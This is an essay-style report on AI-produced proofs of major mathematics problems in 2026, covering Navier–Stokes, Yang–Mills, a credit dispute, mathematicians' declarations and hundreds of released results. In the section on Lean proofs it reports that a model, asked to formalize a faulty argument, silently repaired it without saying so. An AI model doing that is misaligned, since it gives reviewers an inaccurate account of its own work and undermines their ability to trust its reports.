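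OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of C and D, with a version in Lean. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a whirlpool that shrinks and stretches as it spirals inwards, and its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite.

The force has to be smooth, or the problem would be too easy. You could choose any motion, however violent, and calculate the force that would produce it. In the one-number version, let the rate of growth be *v*² + *f* and choose *v* = 2/(1 − *t*). This requires a force of −2/(1 − *t*)², which is infinite at *t* = 1, so the example shows only that an infinite force can produce an infinite speed. But if you choose *v* = 1/(1 − *t*) + (1 − *t*), the force is −3 − (1 − *t*)². It changes smoothly from −4 to −3 and always pushes backwards, yet the speed still becomes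 infinite, because the infinite parts of the other terms cancel. OpenAI's proof depends on a similar cancellation between acceleration, pressure, viscosity and the other terms throughout a three-dimensional fluid.

The result is about the limits of the equations. It does not mean that water can move infinitely fast, because real fluids consist of molecules.

### The Spanish method and OpenAI's agents

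The idea of using the outside force came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains how unusual they were. Since 2013, when two other researchers found signs of a blowup in a simulated cylinder of fluid and then proved it, most people in the field had relied on computers. Martínez-Zoroa worked without them. ("I don't use AI: I have Luis," Córdoba likes to joke.)

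Their method combines infinitely many smooth layers of fluid motion into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", which blows up even though no single layer does. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one, just as infinitely many smooth waves can add up to a jagged line. By 2023 the pair had produced a blowup for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, but their force was too rough to meet the Clay conditions. Somebody still had to find a cascade whose total force stayed smooth.

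OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September, using an internal model still in training. According to OpenAI, it set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

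Published estimates of the cost range from "several million dollars", the figure OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine, to $15 million. The software developer Willison got the higher figure by pricing 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. But that total covers all the problems the agents worked on. They produced only about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at the same rates. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that OpenAI's representatives also said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

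### The quarrel with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same approach for about a year with Levent Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July. Alpöge works for Anthropic, but both men say this was a private collaboration. They used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. The dates come from the two sides' own accounts. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) sets many of them side by side.

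| 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain a blowup for Euler with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Verify it in Lean and start making it readable | |
| 28 August | | Starts training the new model |
| 1 September | | Hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and launches its agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician about the rumours | Asks for details and offers computing power |
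| 5 September | | Agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to Bubeck by phone | Finishes the Lean check |
| 7 September | Publish just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes |

Buckmaster was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying a smooth outside force. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex, and he says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports his allegations that OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on the result and that Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor. He says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

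OpenAI denied the allegations. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck says the company did not use the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that it recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force. It had given separate groups of agents all four official statements, which would explain why some of them worked with an outside force. The agents could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers on their own. But the company says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it calls this "unlikely".

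OpenAI admits that it started because of the rumour. "We were curious if ours could do it too," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Gowers suggested in May that a proof's difficulty could be measured by the hints an expert would need. By that measure, hearing that somebody has just solved a Millennium problem is a useful hint, though in this case it was false, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved one.

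### What the objections take away

The objection about the outside force is the only one that affects what OpenAI proved. Most experts write the equations without the force term, *f*, because they assumed it made no difference, and Scientific American predicted that some of them would say OpenAI had used a loophole. They can fairly say that the theorem is narrower than the headlines, because it does not show that a fluid can break down without an outside force. That question was still open in September. (A stronger Navier–Stokes result followed on 20 November.) They could make the same objection to Buckmaster and Alpöge's theorem, which also needs a force.

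But denying that OpenAI had solved the prize problem would mean changing the problem's terms after the fact, because Statement C has allowed a force since 2000. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

Fefferman also said that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. This reduces the credit due to the AI for the central idea. Mathematicians also divide credit this way between people. Grigori Perelman used a method of Richard Hamilton's to prove the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026. He turned down the million-dollar prize partly because he thought Hamilton deserved as much credit as he did. Nobody concludes from this that Perelman didn't prove the conjecture.

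The remaining step was also hard. Córdoba told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock", and that a complete proof would be a big surprise to them. Even with AI's help, Buckmaster and Alpöge took most of a year to solve the easier Euler case.

OpenAI's staff deserve some of the credit too. Buckmaster says the company first told him and Alpöge that the model had needed very little human input. By the company's account, people chose which problem to concentrate on, supplied the Euler solution and arranged for groups to exchange ideas. That is much more guidance than the model had for the unit distance conjecture, although it doesn't seem to have included a plan for the proof.

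The money has no bearing on the theorem, but it does matter if someone claims that the AI is more efficient than a human mathematician, just as AlphaGo Zero's millions of practice games mattered to claims about how fast it learned. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. That is a lot of effort for one proof, but universities have paid people to study these equations for generations, and nobody discounts their theorems because of the salaries.

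The objection about cost is stronger when it concerns access. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls it "a major problem" that only OpenAI can use the model. It also credits Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and their colleague Fan Zheng with the strategy, but still joins "in admiration and celebration of this achievement".

OpenAI's conduct mostly affects how much praise the company deserves, not whether the proof is correct or the theorem important. Rushing in with far greater resources after hearing of someone else's progress would also look bad if a rival university department did it, so people aren't applying a special standard to AI. But if the pair's drafts did influence the model through its training data, the pair would deserve part of the credit for the model's ideas, and the proof would be weaker evidence of what the model can do by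 itself.

Buckmaster did not belittle the result, though he had more reason to than anyone. He called what was happening "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" and wrote the next morning that the abilities of the latest models were a far bigger story than his complaint.

### Yang–Mills

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills, another Millennium problem. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced the kind of theory that physicists now use to describe the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together.

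DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese article on the announcement, explains the idea behind Yang–Mills theory with clocks. If every city puts its clocks forward an hour, the time differences between cities stay the same. If each city changes its clocks by a different amount, a traveller needs a record of the changes to make sense of the local time. In a Yang–Mills theory, a field that fills space provides this record, and the field's particles carry the force. The settings that change in the theory are more complicated than clock times because the order of two changes matters. The force-carrying particles therefore also act on one another, which makes the theory very hard to work with.

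Physicists have calculated with such theories for decades, and several Nobel Prizes have been awarded for work on them. But nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Solving the prize problem requires proving this and also proving that there is a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI proved the existence part for the pure theory, which contains the force carriers but no matter. The objection that "it's only half the problem" is therefore correct, and it would apply equally to a physicist's proof.

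This time, before publishing, the company gave the proof to five outside physicists, whom it called shepherds. It asked them to check the proof, explain it, trace the earlier work behind it and decide how to release it. David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired the group. It also included Arthur Jaffe, who had written the official description of the problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Edward Witten.

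This annoyed other mathematicians. The day after the announcement, nine of them demanded that OpenAI publish immediately, according to Lausson's *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* (2026). The five physicists refused because they had 1,147 formidably difficult pages to check, as Lausson's *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* (2026) reports, and did not want to release them before they were sure.

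Lean could confirm that each step followed from the last, so Douglas, Gross and colleagues spent their time on the definitions. Their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), says the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory.

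An existence theorem can be too weak. For example, a theorem that some theory satisfies the general rules of quantum physics might be true just because a theory in which particles never interact satisfies them. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. It was reasonable in October to worry that a Lean proof might not prove what the press release claimed, but in November there was good reason to stop worrying.

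Douglas and colleagues also found that the earlier work behind the construction "is not properly credited". Like Wood's complaint about the unit distance paper, this reduces OpenAI's credit but does not affect the theorem. The committee said it wanted a policy it could apply to anyone, which is a good safeguard against discounting AI work. It also ended its secrecy and released everything it still held. It still thought a short delay was useful, but decided that physicists as a whole should set the rules.

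### Two declarations

Mathematicians had begun to organise before either result. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), dated 2 June, came out of a workshop the previous September, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Its working group included Walter Dean, who together with Naibo had argued that important problems would stay hard for machines, and Naskrecki, who describes in a lecture on Lean how machines are getting better at them.

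The declaration says that proofs should give understanding as well as certainty, and that authors must find and credit the human sources of a machine's ideas. Michael Harris, another member of the group, wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the declaration warns policymakers that technology companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate. That warning was fairly accurate. OpenAI did solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but its first Yang–Mills theorem proved slightly less than the company had announced.

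The declaration also says that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". This makes sense for responsibility, because somebody has to answer for mistakes and a program can't. It is harder to justify for credit. If people get all the credit whatever the machine did, readers can no longer tell from the names on a paper who or what had the idea, and an AI's absence from the list is not evidence that it contributed little.

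On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, describes the declaration's argument in detail.

The medallists accept that language models can now solve important open problems in several areas of mathematics. Like Bessis, they regard solving problems as a means to understanding and a rough measure of it, and they object to AI companies using problems as a benchmark. When people solve a famous problem, others discuss and simplify the new idea until students can learn it. The medallists argue that companies producing true-or-false answers ever faster could ruin the conditions in which ideas grow. They also complain that companies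 announce results before anyone has time to write them up properly, pick out the new ideas and cite earlier work.

The events of that week support what they say about haste. OpenAI announced its proof three days after the agents finished it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making their own proofs readable, but published early because of the rumours. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop".

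The fear that understanding will disappear has less evidence so far. Gasarch cites Sendov's conjecture, which says that if all the zeros of a polynomial lie in a disc of radius 1, then each zero has a critical point (a point where the derivative is zero) within distance 1. Tao had proved this for polynomials of high enough degree. In August Lech Mazur used an AI tool to prove the remaining cases, and Tao soon published an explanation of the proof. Tao calls this kind of explanation "digestion", which Gasarch nominated as word of the year. Gasarch also wondered whether people would keep doing it, or end up like students who hand in homework written by ChatGPT without reading it.

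Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which is too long for any one person to absorb. He doesn't think it is necessarily a fault if a whole community has to work out what an AI's proof means. He is right about the history, but a community needs time to do this work, and the medallists were complaining that companies did not allow enough.

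### Aaronson's shell game

Scott Aaronson lost patience with the sceptics on 15 September in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026). He describes a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can solve Millennium problems, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will reconsider when it does something more. He adds that they did deny it and that they won't reconsider.

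Aaronson writes that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI started solving the Clay problems. He suggests imagining how the news of the past few weeks would have looked in 2006. This is a good way to catch discounting, because people have to judge the result by the standard they held before it. He applies the test to himself too, and says that he was wrong about AI and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of its dangers, was right.

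It is a less reliable guide to what the news means. In 1979 Hofstadter would have taken an unbeatable chess program as a sign of general intelligence, and he would have been wrong. People in 2006 may also have been wrong about what else a machine that solved a Millennium problem could do. Someone who now openly says they were wrong has changed their mind for a reason, which Aaronson's players never admit to doing. Aaronson's own conclusion, that the Singularity (runaway progress driven by AI) has already begun, needs more evidence than theorems can provide.

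Aaronson doesn't name any of the players, and some mathematicians clearly weren't among them. Gasarch set a test, saw a machine pass it and said his earlier doubts had been mistaken. The medallists have an even better answer, because many mathematicians never saw solving problems as the purpose of their work. The mathematician Collas (2026), writing about AI, quotes William Thurston's 1994 remark that "what we are producing is human understanding". Tao also took this position before the Navier–Stokes result, in a July talk described in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He asked his audience to assume that AI would soon succeed at a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, and then to ask what mathematics is for.

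Mathematicians also apply this standard to one another. Fefferman and Buckmaster gave their highest praise to two people who had found the idea but not finished the proof, and Buckmaster says he had told colleagues the same in private.

This answer works only for people who already held that view and accept what the machine did, not for those who said that AI would never solve a Millennium problem and now say that solving one just takes enough computers.

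## The release of hundreds of proofs in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model. The company grouped them into 372 results, each of which solved an open problem or made progress on one. An advisory group that included Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten had recommended the release. Within two days OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error.

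*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published results for roughly one in eleven. Wood had pointed out in May that a single success doesn't show how often AI claims a proof and is wrong. This time OpenAI gave the number of attempts, which is part of what she wanted, but not how many produced false proofs. Besides the three withdrawals, 14 proofs needed repairs in the first few days. Leech and colleagues call this normal for research at this level.

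According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had Lean proofs of the main results of 300 manuscripts, about 42% of the total. People would have to check the rest.

A single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the October results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues put the cost, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000 a result, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per published result if the failures cost as much as the successes. This weakened an objection that a sceptic could still make after Navier–Stokes, with its 10,000 agents, that AI solves hard problems only when somebody spends millions of dollars on each one. Gasarch's old doubt about counterexamples hardly applied either, because only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples.

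The most famous result did not come from a single prompt. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all have real part exactly ½. Mathematicians knew only that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, and the model proved that none is above 7/8. Mathematicians had long expected that even this "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" would require new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof instead connected old ideas in ways nobody had noticed.

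### The Unique Games Conjecture

For computer scientists, the biggest surprise was probably a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem each choose a number from 0 to 4, counting in a circle so that 0 comes after 4. Bob's number must be one more than Ann's, Cem's one more than Bob's, and Ann's three more than Cem's. If Ann chooses 0, Bob has to choose 1 and Cem 2, and three more than 2 is 0, so all the rules hold. If Ann's number had to be two more than Cem's instead, no choice would satisfy all three rules, though you could satisfy any two.

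This is a unique game, a network of rules between pairs of people in which one person's choice fixes the other's. You can easily tell whether all the rules can hold at once by trying each number for Ann and following the rules around the network. But if even a few rules have to be broken, this method fails, because you don't know which ones to ignore. Khot conjectured that when people have enough numbers to choose from, it is NP-hard to tell a network where 99% of the rules can hold from one where at most 1% can. He conjectured that this is true however close those figures are to 100% and 0%. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

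The conjecture matters because of what it implies about approximate solutions. Suppose you want to divide the people in a network into two teams so that as many friendships as possible are split between the teams. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a fast method known since the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum. It assigns each person an arrow in a space of many dimensions, turns friends' arrows as far apart as it can, and cuts the space in half at random to form the teams. For three people who are all friends, the arrows end up 120° apart. A random cut separates two such arrows with probability 120/180, or 2/3, so on average it splits two of the three friendships, which is the most any division can split.

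On some networks the method does worse than that, and people spent years trying to improve the 87.8%. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and that many other problems have similar limits. If P = NP, these limits wouldn't matter, because even the best division would be easy to find. The theorem shows that these approximations are as hard as the friends problem, but somebody still has to prove that the friends problem is hard.

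Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes some of the texts she sent him on the night of the release. She said the paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and was impossible to read without AI help. She also said it mentioned a lot of earlier work without explaining how that work could be used despite known impossibility results. To find out what one crucial component was supposed to do, she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which pieced together an answer from claims throughout the paper.

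She also thought the proof was original. Proofs in this area usually replace each person's choice with a long string of bits, called a code, so that a test can catch most cheating by reading only a few of them. The model invented "a completely new bizarre code" instead of using either of the codes she knew best, and she called its recursive construction "alien craziness". She still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists, but she said there was a lot to learn from the model.

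Moshkovitz criticised the writing, as a referee would. Her criticism doesn't count against the theorem, which has a Lean certificate. Her description of the code is evidence against the objection that the model only rearranged what it had read.

It would also be hard to argue that everyone expected the result, since many of her colleagues had doubted that the conjecture was true. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls three forecasts. In 2006 he thought somebody would prove it by 2011, which was wrong, and in 2016 he thought somebody would prove it by 2026, which was right. In 2026 he predicted a proof by 2046. He calls that forecast "right literally but wrong really", because in January he expected the proof to take another ten to twenty years.

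People might have proved this without AI. A team led by Dor Minzer at MIT was close and had proved related statements. On 11 September it heard rumours of OpenAI's work and hurried to publish first, according to *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

### Surprises and bad writing

Five days after the release, Gasarch (2026) published *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, which covers half a dozen of the results. One concerns how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with a network of 1,581 points, and OpenAI's model has now ruled out five.

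The AI proved that if any five-colouring exists, then so does one that is regular enough to measure in a certain weak sense, and that no colouring of that kind exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but nobody had used them to prove something about all colourings. Gasarch had made the reasonable guess that the proof was only computation, a search for a bigger network, but he looked at it and found that he was wrong.

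The proof that impressed him most was of a conjecture by Erdős and Paul Turán. They conjectured that if the reciprocals of a list of whole numbers have a sum that grows without limit, the list contains evenly spaced runs of every length. The primes are such a list, and 5, 11, 17, 23, 29 is a run of five. In 2020 Bloom and Olof Sisask proved that every such list has a run of three. Gasarch thought people might be able to prove it for runs of four, but not for longer ones. The model proved it for every length, with a version in Lean.

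Some results went against experts' expectations. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could quickly carry out any quantum operation if it could consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. The model proved that it could, though Aaronson says most of his colleagues expected the opposite.

Other mathematicians recognised their own ideas in the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric space with another borrowed from a different field. The model used the trick, and two papers that grew out of it, to solve two problems that he thought could hardly be less alike. He called the solutions "deeply creative". His papers could be cited as evidence that the ideas were already in the literature, but Sauer was more struck by where the model had used those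 ideas.

The most common complaint was about the writing. In *This is normal bad work*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has to explain which steps are new and which are well known, and that journals send papers back when they don't. She holds OpenAI to the same rule and says that it failed to credit ideas and sliced 372 results into 719 files. Gasarch noticed that one paper misquoted the previous record for the problem it addressed, which made him wonder what else was wrong. These criticisms are fair and, as Huiberts' title suggests, ordinary.

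They are also easier to fix than a false theorem. Lance Fortnow asked Anthropic's model Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games paper and got one, and Gasarch wondered why OpenAI had not done the same. *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite the papers and complete their citations. OpenAI promised $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians examine and build on results from AI.

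### A faster Fourier transform

Another result seems easy to dismiss as having no practical use. The Fourier transform takes a list of *n* numbers, such as measurements of a sound at regular intervals, and calculates how much of each frequency the sound contains. Doing this directly takes about *n*² steps, because each of the *n* frequencies depends on all *n* numbers.

The fast Fourier transform, which dates from the 1960s, splits a list of *n* numbers into its odd-numbered and even-numbered entries, transforms each half by the same method, and combines the two results in about *n* steps. You can halve the list about log₂ *n* times before only single numbers remain, so the whole calculation takes about *n* log₂ *n* steps. For a million numbers, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Phones, medical scanners and video compression depend on this algorithm.

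Nobody had improved on *n* log *n* in about sixty years. OpenAI's October algorithm takes about *n* times log *n* to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's", as Aaronson puts it. With thirteen nines, and ignoring constant factors, the old method would take 30 billion steps to transform a billion numbers, and the new one would save a hundredth of a step. Halving the work would require a list whose length has so many digits that the digit count is itself a number with three trillion digits.

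So it was correct to say that this algorithm had no practical use. Many published algorithms, including several for multiplying matrices, are faster only for impossibly large inputs, and people say the same about those. But researchers had wanted to know whether *n* log *n* was a natural limit, and a saving of any size would show that it wasn't. In their notes on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, Leech and colleagues rate it separately for significance ("unprecedented if true") and practicality ("none"). "No practical use" is a fair correction to anyone who promised faster phones, but people who use it to suggest that nothing much has happened are discounting the result.

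It can also go out of date quickly. Andreas Maier reported in December that OpenAI had proved on 24 November that about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations are enough in the standard model of such calculations, and that no method in that model can do better. For a billion numbers, the square root of log *n* is between 5 and 6, while log *n* is about 30. Whether the difference will be noticeable in practice depends on the constant factors.

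### Do the Lean proofs match the papers?

According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed four days after the release that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some of the statements are manageable to check. For example, the formal statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raised a subtler objection that month in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using OpenAI's September proof as their main case. They accept that Lean has verified the Navier–Stokes theorem, but they argue that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the argument in OpenAI's human-readable paper is correct.

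They begin with a small example, the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factoring is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. The Lean proof is valid, but the argument they asked the model to translate is still wrong. A model that has to keep trying until Lean accepts something can succeed by repairing a bad argument without mentioning it.

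They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. In one of the paper's lemmas, controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of a function is enough to control the first *m* derivatives of another function obtained from it. The closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, so it proves less. The paper's version may well be true, but Lean has not checked it. Astra found this mismatch in under three and a half minutes once they told it which lemma to look at, so AI may also be useful for finding such faults.

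This objection is true, and it would also apply to a human who published one proof and formalized another. How much it reduces the proof's value depends on what you want from it. The formal statement and the Lean check are enough if you only want to know whether the theorem is true, but if you want to learn the method or reuse a lemma, you also need the paper to be right, which a Lean check cannot yet guarantee.

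Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A text may refer to "the least number for which this equation has no solution" when there is no such number, and no algorithm can always tell whether one exists. The result concerns all possible texts, so it is less of a worry for the few hundred that anyone wants to translate. Dean and Naibo's argument about difficulty had the same weakness.

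Their practical evidence is better. In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. It claimed success on 56% of the target statements in one of them, but a Lean user who looked found none without a fatal error. The errors were in the statements themselves, where Lean cannot detect them, and people caught them by reading.

Gasarch took the objection seriously. He wrote that Lean has a good record but that so many machine-written proofs are "uncharted territory", and he expected people to eventually read the proofs, fix them where necessary and get better at writing formal statements. Some of that work has started. In November, *ProofVMM* (2026) proposed a way to grade how thoroughly somebody has audited a Lean proof. It cites Bastounis and colleagues, as well as a tool for matching a paper's statements to those in Lean.

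### Five pages that nobody had written

People did read one of the October proofs closely, partly because it was only nine pages long. It shows that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist.

A Landau–Siegel zero would be a value of *s*, extremely close to 1 but below it, at which a certain kind of series adds up to zero. The plus and minus signs in such a series follow a suitable repeating pattern. In 1 − 1/3*ˢ* + 1/5*ˢ* − 1/7*ˢ* + …, for example, the pattern repeats every four numbers and skips the even ones. In the long run, half the primes get a plus sign and half a minus, but with such a zero nearly all of them would get a minus over a very long range. Number theorists doubted that such zeros exist but could not rule them out, and this uncertainty blocked many theorems about how evenly the primes are spread.

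Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, wrote out every step in 19 pages, checked each line himself, and worked out numerical constants that the original lacked. The proof shows that if such a zero existed, a certain whole number would have to be both large and small. For example, if 2, 3, 5 and 7 all divide a positive whole number, it is at least 210, so if you also know that it is below 100, one of your assumptions is false.

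The proof calculates its whole number from a large table of expressions *a* + *b*√*d* + *c*√2 + *e*√(2*d*), where *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* are whole numbers and *d* depends on the pattern of signs. If a prime *p* has a minus sign, raising √*d* to the power *p* has the same effect as changing its sign, apart from a multiple of *p*. For example, with *d* = 5 and *p* = 3, (√5)³ is 5√5, which differs from −√5 by 6√5, a multiple of 3. The table can then be rewritten so that many of its entries are multiples of *p*, so a high power of *p* must divide the final number. If a Landau–Siegel zero existed, high powers of almost every prime would divide the number, and it would have to be larger than the entries in the table allow.

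*A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) replaced much of this with a counting argument and a theorem that David Masser published in 1981. Kerr's version takes about six pages, and Ben Green of Oxford reduced the proof to five, according to 凤凰网. By the end of the month, *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) cited at least half a dozen versions besides OpenAI's.

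The number theorist Abhishek Saha asked why mathematicians had missed the proof for decades if five pages were enough. A commenter called Tristan had already suggested an unkind answer on Aaronson's blog. If an autocomplete could produce such theorems, he wrote, one had to wonder "how intellectually demanding the enterprise was to begin with". He added that his own field, algebraic geometry, still needed real creativity, though Aaronson's post had already listed it among the fields with astounding new results.

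A finished proof looks easy because it leaves out everything that didn't work. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and at each step an expert could think of ten reasonable things to try. A reader only has to check 20 steps, but whoever looked for the proof faced 10²⁰ possible routes, many of which would have looked promising for weeks before failing.

The √2 is a good example. It does not appear in the problem, and a reader can accept it in a second. Without it, the table would contain only expressions *a* + *b*√*d*, and the upper and lower limits on the final number would be roughly equal, so there would be no contradiction. Adding √2 lowers the upper limit just enough to produce one. By Gowers's measure, which counts the hints an expert would need, this proof may be quite easy, since "try adding √2" is a very short hint, although nobody had thought of giving it.

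The Decoder reports that in May, after the unit distance result, Daniel Litt guessed that famous problems can have short solutions either because researchers hold on to a mistaken assumption or because the solution needs ideas from somewhere else. Both would be reasons to think that other open problems are easier than they look, which is a fair conclusion to draw from this proof. But saying that this problem had been easy all along would discount the proof, since nobody seems to have called it easy before October. Banks calls it one of the central problems of its field, and Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, refers to many failed attempts to solve it.

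Jared Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, said that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests that P ≠ NP, because they are so hard to find and so quick to check. The proofs illustrate the conjecture well, but they are weak evidence for it, because they were hard for people to find, while the model that found them spent an average of about three hours of computing on each problem.

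## The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

OpenAI's October release had shown that no zero of Riemann's function has a real part above 7/8. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude lowered that limit to 1/2. The function's nontrivial zeros lie symmetrically on either side of 1/2, so this proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### What the hypothesis says about primes

Primes become rarer among larger numbers. Near a number *x*, about one whole number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, ln *x* is about 13.8, so roughly one number in fourteen is prime. Adding up 1/ln *x* for every whole number *x* from 2 to *n* gives an estimate of the number of primes up to *n*.

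| *n* | Primes up to *n* | Prediction too high by about | √*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 | 9 | 32 |
| 1 million | 78,498 | 130 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | 1,700 | 31,623 |
| 1 trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 38,000 | 1,000,000 |

Mathematicians have known since 1896 that the error shrinks towards zero as a percentage of the count. The Riemann hypothesis is the much stronger claim that the error never gets much bigger than √*n*. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that you would expect this if each number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. Coin tosses behave similarly. In a million tosses, the number of heads typically misses half a million by about 500, which is half the square root of a million.

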